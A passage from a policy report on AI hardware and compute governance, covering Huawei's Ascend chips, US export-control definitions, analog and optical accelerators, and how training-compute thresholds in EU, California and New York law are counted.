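The ratio of two chips' TPPs gives a first estimate of how many slower chips are needed to replace a faster one. Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 8,000. On paper, two of them match Nvidia's H100 and about seven match its B300. The number needed in practice is usually higher, because a large group of chips loses time to communication, breakdowns and immature software.

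Huawei's CloudMatrix384 shows how far engineering can reduce those losses. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a machine with 384 Ascend 910 chips and 192 CPUs in 16 racks. The paper's throughput figures imply that each Ascend can perform about 1,504 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,000, 76 per cent of the H100's. The machine can therefore do about as much arithmetic per second as 290 H100s.

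The two-die version of Huawei's 910, which analysts call the 910C, has a higher TPP than the newer 950. Epoch AI suggests that manufacturing explains this. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, which measure about 665 square millimetres each. Huawei relies much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry, for the 950, and reduced the die size to about 400 square millimetres, probably because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

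Any chip in a CloudMatrix384 can exchange data with any other at nearly the speed it gets within its own eight-chip node. The paper reports that bandwidth between nodes is less than 3 per cent lower. This requires a lot of networking hardware. Each of the 48 nodes contains seven switch chips and the central racks hold another 112, a total of 448 for 384 accelerators. Four of the system's 16 racks contain only communication equipment. Nvidia's NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, uses 18 switch chips.

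SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 draws about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's NVL72. The Huawei machine does about 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so it uses roughly 2.4 times as much electricity per operation, which a buyer with cheap electricity can accept.

**Memory.** An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's 910C carries 128 gigabytes but does three quarters as much arithmetic, so matching one H100's arithmetic with 910Cs takes about 168 gigabytes. The extra capacity helps hold very large models, but HBM is the part Huawei finds hardest to get, and using weaker chips doubles the amount it needs.

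Clusters with more chips break down more often, and one failed chip can stop a whole training run until the operators restart it from a saved copy. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster with seven times as many chips would stop more than twice an hour.

Serving a finished model is easier than training one, and the Ascend does it well. On DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, each Ascend processed 5,655 input tokens and generated 1,943 output tokens a second. The paper compares this with 6,288 and 2,172 for the H100, so about 1.1 Ascends did the work of one H100. DeepSeek's own best results on the H800 were faster, and the Ascend reached 72 per cent of their input speed and 84 per cent of their output speed. These comparisons are not independent side-by-side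 tests, because Huawei helped write the Ascend software and the Nvidia figures come from other teams' published results with different settings.

Training has gone less smoothly. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Training a large model on Ascends is possible, though, at least for Huawei, which designed them. Its researchers trained Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends at 30 per cent of their peak speed.

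Huawei is now planning much larger machines. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins 8,192 chips, too many for every pair to communicate at full speed, so performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*, the full cluster would deliver 524 exaflops at 8-bit precision and cover about nine football pitches. It would contain roughly 524,000 Ascend 950s, and about 78,000 B300s would match it in 4-bit arithmetic.

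### The foreign direct product rule and equipment controls

All of these Ascend chips fall well within 3A090.a, with performance densities of about 9 for the 910C and 10 for the 950, but it is hard to identify anyone who would need an American licence for them.

The foreign direct product rule is the main US tool for controlling chips made abroad. It covers chips that meet both a product test and a destination test. A foreign-made chip meets the product test if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. It meets the destination test if it is going to a listed country or company. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American tools, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Huawei meets both tests, and TSMC needs a US licence to ship it. BIS applied a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020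 and another to advanced AI chips for China in 2022.

TSMC obeys the rule because it has American customers and needs American suppliers, so a buyer who wants to break the rule has to deceive TSMC. Epoch AI says that in 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. SMIC uses American tools too, so the rule can also cover an Ascend made in Shanghai, but SMIC and Huawei are already on a US blacklist and have much less to lose. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei had probably obtained its Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips in breach of US rules, and that anyone using them without authorisation risked penalties. The warning does little to deter a Chinese laboratory, but it may deter a bank in Kuala Lumpur with business in New York. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is now looking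 for buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, which makes deterring foreign buyers more important.

Ascend chips therefore represent a loss of leverage rather than a gap in what the controls cover. If Chinese factories eventually replace all their American tools and software, the legal claim will lapse too, and no new definition of a controlled chip could restore it.

The United States and its allies can still restrict what Chinese factories buy. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in the same rule that first restricted AI chips. The Netherlands does not let ASML sell China its extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Epoch AI expects these restrictions to prevent SMIC from moving beyond a 5-nanometre-class process before 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a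 square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

Equipment controls also have gaps. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors without finer printing. Epoch AI found that export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. But the first Ascend chip to use the technique is due in 2030, and stacking large, hot AI chips is much harder than stacking the small phone chips Huawei is practising on.

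### Huawei's output in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, up from 800,000 in 2025. By its estimate, these would match the peak AI performance of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Its figure for Nvidia is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

Memory explains most of the shortfall, as Epoch AI's breakdown shows:

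| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI admits that the smuggling figures are guesswork, but even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving models, Huawei's share in 2028 would be about 3 per cent.

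Huawei is more confident in its own announcements. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. It is now due in the first quarter of 2027, and Huawei says the 960 is about twice as fast as its predecessor, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). In the same announcement, Huawei conceded that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, so the earlier date will add little computing power unless the memory supply also grows.

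How much leverage the United States has lost depends on its aim. Its 25 to 1 lead in new hardware is enormous if it wants to keep American developers ahead, but the controls have already failed if they are meant to stop Chinese developers from training any model above a fixed size. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, or 8,800 H100-equivalents, would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 33 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, or in a little over two months at 20 per cent.

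### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips buy Ascends instead, which gives Huawei revenue for research and demanding customers who find the faults in its software. Once those customers have rewritten their programs for CANN, Huawei's software platform, they have less reason to return to Nvidia even if Washington loosens the controls. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said this autumn that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). CSET makes a similar argument about CPUs, and the game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues has the same mechanism.

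Defenders of the controls reply that China would have built the industry anyway, and that the controls have mainly made this harder. China's government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced the first Ascend 910 in 2018, four years before the United States restricted AI chips. Epoch AI agrees that the controls have slowed Huawei and raised its costs, through both its memory supply and its manufacturing process. But it also accepts part of the critics' case, because Chinese laboratories working on Ascends are giving Huawei the kind of feedback that helped make CUDA so good, although they still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

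The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling finished chips increases demand for Ascends, while restrictions on memory and equipment limit how many Huawei can make. At present supply is the tighter limit. Huawei cannot fill the orders it already has, so additional customers turning away from Nvidia would do little to increase its output in 2026. The critics' argument becomes stronger as supply improves. Epoch AI expects the ratio of Nvidia's usable HBM to what Chinese factories can supply to Huawei to fall from 73 to 11 by 2028, and by then Huawei will have had several years of extra revenue and better software.

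CPUs are an exception. They rarely use HBM, so the memory controls hardly restrain Chinese CPU designers. A shift in demand from Intel to Loongson is therefore more likely to increase Chinese chip production. The United States also has less to gain from restricting CPUs.

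## Analog, neuromorphic and optical hardware

A chip's TPP depends on how many multiplications it does per second and the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Some experimental processors have no obvious value for either. Analog chips multiply with electric currents, spiking chips work only when a signal arrives, and optical chips compute with light. US export rules explicitly covered all three in October 2022, but BIS removed that wording a year later.

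### Analog arrays

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a grid of weights. A digital chip fetches each weight from memory before using it. An analog in-memory array instead stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a device placed where two wires cross. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. The current through each device equals voltage times conductance, and the currents that flow into one column add up. If two rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts through conductances of 10 and 5 microsiemens, each contributes 1 microampere and the column's total current is 2 microamperes. The array does all its multiplications at once without moving any weights, which saves much of the energy a GPU uses to move data to and from memory.

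Engineers rate the speed of such an array by counting the operations a digital chip would need to get the same answer. The rating depends on how accurately the chip reads its columns. IBM rated its 2023 analog chip, which has 64 arrays, at 63.1 trillion operations per second in a fast mode and 16.1 trillion in a more accurate one.

Bit length is harder to define, because a regulator could reasonably use the precision of the device, the converter or the final answer. Converters at the edge of the array turn currents into numbers that are often 8 bits long, but noise can make the last few bits meaningless. The final answer can also be more precise than the devices that produce it. In October 2025 a Peking University team inverted 16 × 16 matrices at 24-bit precision with devices that each hold only about 3 bits, by repeatedly correcting a rough first answer.

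### Spiking chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's nerve cells. In the spiking kind, each artificial neuron is nearly idle until a pulse, or spike, arrives from a connected neuron. It then adds to a running total and sends out its own spike if the total passes a threshold.

The amount of work a neuromorphic chip does depends on its input. Intel's Loihi 2 has room for about a million neurons and 120 million connections. If the average neuron fires ten times a second, the chip handles 1.2 billion connection events a second. If it fires a thousand times a second, the chip handles 120 billion. Many spikes carry a single bit, so the receiving neuron adds a weight without multiplying. Loihi 2 spikes can also carry a number of up to 32 bits.

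Intel has published two speeds for Hala Point, a research machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It can do up to 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second on conventional neural networks, or 380 trillion "synaptic" operations a second. Per chip, the first figure gives a TPP of about 139 and the second gives 2.6. Intel measured the higher speed on a network with nine tenths of its connections removed and about a tenth of its neurons active, so it seems to include work that the chip skipped, which TPP doesn't count. The choice makes no legal difference for Loihi 2, because both figures are below the TPP of 1,600 at which 3A090 starts.

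A rule about chips could set a compute threshold for neuromorphic hardware, so Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) go too far in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* when they call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to it. BIS could define a spike operation and ask for the chip's theoretical peak, as it does for GPUs, although a spiking chip would normally run much further below its peak than a GPU does.

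### Optical processors

An optical processor encodes its inputs in the brightness or phase of light, passes the light through components that weaken and recombine the beams, and measures the sums with detectors. The photonics company Lightelligence has built one with a programmable 64 × 64 grid that takes new inputs a billion times a second, which gives 2 × 64 × 64 × 10⁹, or about 8.2 trillion, operations a second. A designer can multiply this figure without enlarging the grid by sending several colours of light through it at once. Precision depends partly on brightness because a dim beam has proportionally more noise, so an operator can gain useful bits by turning up the laser.

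Counting operations becomes almost arbitrary when the optics are fixed. An ordinary glass lens produces a Fourier transform of the light passing through it, which a computer would need many operations to calculate. Tsinghua University's ACCEL chip, from 2023, sends an image through a fixed patterned layer before an analog circuit classifies it. Its designers credit it with 4,600 trillion operations a second, over 99 per cent of them in the optics. If each counted as an 8-bit operation, ACCEL's TPP would be 36,800, more than twice that of an H100, even though the chip only sorts small images into a handful of categories.

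### The analog clause and its replacement

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to account for such hardware in the original 3A090 of October 2022, which covered "analog, multi-value, or multi-level 'primitive computational units'" as well as ordinary digital processors. It scored these units at trillions of operations per second "multiplied by 8", so nobody had to work out a bit length for them. Another clause added the analog and digital scores together, so a designer could not lower a chip's score by splitting the work between the two kinds of circuit.

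In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced these clauses with a single phrase, "digital processing units".

| | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Units covered | Digital, analog, multi-value, multi-level, or any mix | "Digital processing units" |
| Counting operations | 2N − 1 each time a unit updates an output from N inputs | 2 for each multiply-accumulate step |
| Bit length | Longest input or output; fixed at 8 for analog units | Longer input to the multiplication |
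| Devices named | Memristors, photonics, spintronics, spiking units and others | None of these |
| Links to other chips | At least 600 GB/s | No condition |

BIS said it was simplifying a calculation that exporters had found unclear. One commenter had pointed out that programmable chips have no inherent speed to calculate. BIS considered writing a guide for exporters, but after consulting its technical advisers it decided to change the text instead. In explaining the new entry, BIS gave no reason for dropping analog units. Perhaps it saw no analog product worth controlling. It described the new paragraphs as expanding the scope of control, which was true for digital chips but hardly for analog ones.

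BIS could still argue from the 2023 wording that one digital unit brings an analog chip into the entry and that everything on the chip then counts toward its performance. The entry covers a chip "having one or more digital processing units", and nearly every analog chip has some digital circuitry to handle the steps between arrays. The formula counts performance "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit", without the word "digital". The notes also still list "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" as examples. But an exporter could reply that in-memory processors can be digital too, and that BIS deleted the analog clause from this entry. The exporter's reading seems more natural.

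The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the phrase when it republished the entry in February 2025, and its case-by-case review policy (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) uses the same definition of TPP. The companion entry for computers, 4A090, expressly includes "analog computers", but only if they contain a chip covered by 3A090.

An analog chip outside 3A090 can still fall under 3A991.p, a less strict entry that covers chips doing at least 8 trillion operations a second and doesn't contain the word "digital". But that entry's licence requirement applies to countries such as Iran and North Korea, so it would not normally stop a sale to China.

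### Scoring an analog chip

Suppose an analog array has 256 rows and 256 columns and takes 100 nanoseconds to read. Under the 2022 rule each column performs 2 × 256 − 1 = 511 operations per read, so the array performs

511 × 256 ÷ (100 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 1.31 × 10¹² operations per second.

Multiplied by 8, this gives a score of about 10.5. A chip would need 459 such arrays to reach 4,800. One with 1,024 arrays would score far above that, but how far depends on the convention:

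| Convention | Score |
|---|---|
| 2022 clause, with N = 256 | About 10,700 |
| 2022 clause, with each weight also counted as an input | About 21,400 |
| 2023 formula, 8-bit inputs | About 10,700 |
| 2023 formula, 4-bit inputs and weights | About 5,400 |
| 2023 formula, 8-bit inputs fed in over eight reads | About 1,300 |

The second row reflects a drafting error in the 2022 notes, which instructed exporters to count each modifiable weight as an input. This makes N equal to 512 and roughly doubles the usual number of operations. The last row is for a common design that feeds in one bit at a time, and the count includes only complete 8-bit products.

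The 2022 entry would probably not have covered this chip anyway, because it applied only to chips with links of at least 600 GB/s. The chip's 1,024 arrays together hold one grid of 8,192 × 8,192 weights. Each read takes in 8,192 bytes and produces another 8,192, so even at full speed the chip can use only about 164 GB/s of outside traffic, and its maker would have no reason to fit 600 GB/s links. The 2023 text dropped the condition on links but also the analog units, so on the natural reading it does not cover the chip either. An entry with the 2022 analog wording and no condition on links would cover it.

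It is unclear whether a chip with 1,024 arrays would be worth building. It would store only 67 million weights, so a model with 70 billion weights would need more than a thousand such chips. Each chip would also need several dies in one package, because IBM's 64 arrays take up 144 square millimetres and 1,024 arrays of the same size would take up about 2,300.

### Neural, optical and systolic array computers

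An older entry covers neural, optical and systolic array computers by type, with no minimum speed. It is on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls, and appears on the US and EU lists as 4A004. Even a very slow neural computer therefore needs a licence for export to China.

Coverage then depends entirely on the definitions. A neural computer is a device "designed or modified to mimic the behaviour of a neuron" or a group of them, with a "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on previous data. Loihi 2 fits reasonably well, since it can adjust its connections as it runs. Akida, a low-power chip with on-chip learning that the Australian company BrainChip sells for cameras and sensors, also fits on a literal reading. IBM's NorthPole, a much faster brain-inspired chip, doesn't fit because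 it runs models trained elsewhere and cannot learn. A GPU doesn't fit either, because it changes weights through software. If "weights and numbers" means both, a chip that learns but cannot change how many connections it has would also fall outside the definition.

The optical definition requires logic elements based on "directly coupled optical devices". Many photonic accelerators convert light back into electronic signals after every layer, so it is doubtful whether they qualify. Engineers use the term "systolic array" for a grid of arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbours, as in the core of Google's TPU, but the entry requires data flow that is "dynamically controllable at the logic gate level by the user". A TPU doesn't offer that, and a reprogrammable logic chip fits the wording better.

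In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accidentally weakened this entry. It created a new paragraph, 4A004.z, for computers of these types that also met the 4A090 limits, and exempted that paragraph from the entry's national security controls. Exporters could then ship a neural computer containing a powerful AI chip without a licence to some destinations where a weaker one needed a licence. BIS restored the controls in April 2024. It also worried that an exporter might insert a chip just to move a machine into the new paragraph and use its licence exceptions.

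Controlling machines by type avoids the need to calculate TPP, but type is currently a poor guide to danger. The neural definition covers a camera chip that learns to recognise a face but leaves out NorthPole, which can run a language model.

### What the hardware has done

The table converts published peak speeds into the units used in 3A090. Each score, except those for NorthPole and the H100, assumes that BIS would count all of the device's operations.

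| Hardware | How it computes | Peak speed (trillion operations/s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2, as used in Hala Point | Digital, spiking | About 17 (8-bit) | About 139 |
| IBM analog chip | Phase-change memory | 63.1 (8-bit) | About 505 |
| Lightmatter processor | Optical and electronic | 65.5 (16-bit) | About 1,050 |
| IBM NorthPole | Digital, memory beside each core | About 400 (4-bit) | About 1,600 |
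| Tsinghua ACCEL | Fixed optics and analog circuits | 4,600 | About 36,800 |
| Nvidia H100 | Digital | 989.5 (16-bit) | 15,832 |

NorthPole is the most capable of these at running language models, and it is legally an ordinary digital chip. It has 256 cores, each next to its own memory, so it avoids the transfers to external memory that slow a GPU. Kashif and colleagues describe IBM's 2024 test of a server with 16 NorthPole cards, each with 192 megabytes of memory and an internal bandwidth of 13,000 GB/s, about four times the H100's memory bandwidth. IBM reported that the server ran a 3-billion-parameter model at 28,356 tokens a second across all users, with a latency of less than a millisecond per token for each user. At the lowest latency any GPU in the comparison reached, NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per unit of energy as that GPU.

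The comparison somewhat favored NorthPole. Both systems stored the model's weights in 4 bits, but NorthPole also used 4 bits for the data passing through the model, while the GPUs used 16. The test model was also small, and its 1.5 gigabytes fitted easily into the server's 3 gigabytes of on-chip memory. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 1,750 NorthPole chips just to hold its weights in 4 bits.

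NorthPole's performance density is about 2, below the 3.2 at which 3A090 covers a data-centre chip with a TPP of about 1,600. It also has 22 billion transistors, fewer than the 30 billion at which a foundry must treat a chip as suspect. A Chinese buyer could therefore import it without a licence under 3A090, despite its excellent memory bandwidth. The same gap let Nvidia sell the H20, but NorthPole is a more extreme case. Because NorthPole uses static memory, none of its 13,000 GB/s would count even under the bandwidth measure that BIS introduced in January.

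By late 2025 IBM had built a rack with 288 of the cards. The rack drew 30 kilowatts and ran three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model at 2.8 milliseconds per token. NorthPole and Loihi 2 are both still research prototypes, though. Intel delivered Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024 for brain-scale computing research. Intel researchers later ran a 370-million-parameter language model on Loihi 2 and reported up to three times the throughput of a comparable model on a small GPU, while using half the energy.

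Chinese laboratories are working on every one of these approaches. In August 2025, Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, which connects 960 spiking chips. Together they have over two billion neurons, more than Hala Point has. Peking University's matrix inverter attracted attention for an estimate that larger versions would have over 1,000 times the throughput of leading digital processors. The estimate was for inverting 128 × 128 matrices, while the experiment inverted 16 × 16 ones. Language models also mainly need matrix multiplication, not inversion.

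The few commercial products are modest. In 2025, the American start-up EnCharge announced an analog accelerator for laptops with a speed of over 200 trillion operations a second. The German company Q.ANT delivered a photonic server to the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre that year. Lightmatter demonstrated its optical processor on image recognition, language and Atari games, but its commercial products are optical links between conventional chips.

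### Why training is harder

Almost all of these results are for inference. Training changes each weight by tiny amounts, many thousands of times, and an analog device with a few dozen reliable levels cannot record such small changes accurately. An optical chip must store intermediate results until it can calculate the corrections, usually in electronic memory. In a spiking network, a neuron either fires or it doesn't, so a small change in a weight often has no effect on the output, which leaves gradient descent, the standard training method, without a usable gradient.

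Developers get around this by training on conventional chips and transferring the finished weights, as IBM does for NorthPole. The Chinese Academy of Sciences used hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX to train SpikingBrain, a pair of language models with 7 and 76 billion parameters that borrow ideas from spiking neurons. Some laboratories have trained on the new hardware, but at a much smaller scale. In 2023 a Tsinghua team built a memristor chip that learned simple tasks such as controlling a toy car. In 2024 another Tsinghua team used light to train optical networks with millions of parameters, compared with a trillion or more in the largest language models.

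Controls on training hardware therefore keep whatever leverage they now have, because a developer who plans to run a model on analog chips still needs GPUs or Ascends to train it. Controls on inference hardware are easier to get around, partly because the analog clause is missing and partly because China may be able to make the chips itself. ACCEL's electronic half uses a 180-nanometre process, which is more than twenty years old and which Chinese factories can run without any of the restricted machines. If analog or optical inference ever became practical for large models, BIS could quickly restore the 2022 wording, but Chinese manufacturers would not need a BIS licence to make the chips.

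### Regulating by benchmark

Kashif and colleagues want regulators to assess neuromorphic systems by what they accomplish. They build on NeuroBench, a suite of tests that a consortium of universities and companies proposed in 2023. It sets common tasks for spiking and conventional networks, which can run on neuromorphic chips, GPUs or CPUs. Entrants report accuracy, delay, power and energy per sample in the same format. Before NeuroBench, makers of neuromorphic chips chose tasks that suited their own designs and published results in different units, such as spikes per neuron and joules per inference.

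A task-level measure has an advantage over TPP because it needs no agreed definition of an operation. It would also have shown that the H20 and NorthPole generate text far better than one would predict from their TPP, because of their memory. Kashif and colleagues use NorthPole as evidence that operation counts fail for neuromorphic systems. But NorthPole's operations can be counted, and its strong results come largely from memory bandwidth. A regulator could therefore cover such chips by adding a bandwidth limit, without any benchmark.

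NeuroBench's tasks are too easy to separate dangerous from harmless hardware. According to Kashif and colleagues, they include recognising handwritten digits, small photographs and hand gestures. Even an old phone can recognise handwritten digits. Ranking chips by energy per sample would add to the problem, because a sensor chip that runs on milliwatts could rank above an H100 and be controlled more strictly.

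Benchmark scores also depend on software. A manufacturer could submit a chip with a poor compiler, obtain a favourable classification and release a better compiler after the chips had shipped. TPP is harder to manipulate this way because it is based on theoretical peak performance. Kashif and colleagues themselves point out that chips that learn in use are also difficult to benchmark. Small differences in the weights can alter the behaviour of a whole network, so a test result may no longer be accurate for the same chip a month later.

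A more useful test would measure how fast a chip trains and runs a standard large language model. BIS already requires an independent laboratory to test samples of some chips before they go to China, and the laboratory could run this test at the same time. For digital chips, the result could supplement TPP, and BIS could still use the theoretical peak to catch a manufacturer that withheld software to lower its result. Analog and optical chips have no agreed peak, so BIS would have to choose a convention like the old factor of 8 before it could rely on the test.

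## Counting the operations used in training

Unlike the export rules on chips, training thresholds apply regardless of the hardware a developer uses. The EU and California have such thresholds in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws leave room to argue about what counts as an operation and which operations count toward a given model.

### The thresholds and their consequences

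| Rule | Threshold | Status | Main duties above it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | In force since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
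| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | From January 2027 | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government | None stated |

The European threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must estimate its training compute before the main run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations. The provider can argue that its model is weaker than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. As the most advanced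 models improve, a provider whose model only just passes 10²⁵ has a better case each year. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's enforcement powers now include restricting a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

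California's law defines a "frontier developer" by the number of operations used in training, and a developer has no way to argue its model out. Under the law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or starts a run intended to exceed that number. It must then publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

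New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment copied most of California's definitions. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

Neither state kept the executive order's lower threshold for biology. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about twenty times the order's biological threshold. California's law covers only models trained on "a broad data set" and designed for general output, so a successor to Evo 2 might fall outside it at any size.

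### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers seldom count operations directly. For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, they can use an approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. To predict the next token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, so the total is about 6 operations per parameter for each token.

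Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold but only 38 per cent of the American one.

The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. At 40 per cent:

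(30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (989.5 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 16 per cent higher than the first estimate, probably because the chip-hours include later fine-tuning and some lost time. The Commission tolerates an error of 30 per cent, which covers the difference. But in one of its examples it assumes that H100s run at 50 per cent utilisation, which would put Llama at 5.5 × 10²⁵, or 45 per cent above the 6ND figure. The tolerance also means that a provider could exceed the threshold without having to notify anyone, since the true figure behind an honest estimate of 9.9 × 10²⁴ could be almost 1.3 × 10²⁵.

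The 6ND formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in its context. This computation grows with the length of the context. For Llama, it adds about 4 per cent at the 8,192 tokens Meta used for most of the training, but about two thirds at the 131,072 tokens used near the end. The Commission's guidance seems to misstate when a provider can ignore attention. It compares the length of the context with the model's number of parameters, whereas the original research on scaling laws compared it with the model's width, a far smaller number. On the Commission's wording, a provider could ignore attention for any model with a billion parameters, even with a context of several billion tokens.

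For a sparse model, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. A regulator who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model had exceeded the threshold.

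Developers short of memory often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Doing this throughout a run takes about 8ND operations instead of 6ND. The Commission excludes the repeated work, while the American laws don't mention it. A run estimated at 8 × 10²⁵ operations using 6ND could therefore involve about 1.07 × 10²⁶ actual operations, and California could argue that it had crossed the threshold.

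### What counts as an operation

Article 3(67) of the EU Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these numbers as integers of fixed precision scaled by an exponent, like scientific notation. The American laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations" but do not define either term.

Read literally, the EU definition counts assignments, so a program performs another operation every time it stores a floating-point number. The Commission's formulas sensibly ignore this. A developer could also try to count each multiply-accumulate step as one operation instead of two, which would reduce the count for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 7.5 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold. BIS closed this gap for chips by writing a factor of 2 into the TPP formula, and the Commission's 6ND formula closes it for European providers.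 California and New York have no equivalent text, although a court would probably follow the industry's usual count.

The choice between the two wordings matters more when a developer changes the type of arithmetic. Suppose a training run involves 2 × 10²⁶ multiplications and additions in its matrix arithmetic, plus 10²⁴ other floating-point operations:

| Matrix arithmetic | Count on a literal reading of the EU Act | Count in California and New York |
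|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 2.01 × 10²⁶ | 2.01 × 10²⁶ |
| 4-bit floating point | 2.01 × 10²⁶ | 2.01 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit integer | 10²⁴ | 2.01 × 10²⁶ |
| Analog | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

**Integers.** On a literal reading, the developer of the integer model could do twenty times the work the European threshold allows and still stay well below it. The Commission says providers should count "all operations" equally, but adds "independently of floating-point precision", so it probably had only floating-point formats in mind. Heim recommends that the EU just say "operations", which would fix the problem. In some newer formats, a block of 32 integers shares one exponent. These formats fall between integer and floating-point, but they fit the EU definition fairly well because each number is still an integer scaled by an exponent.

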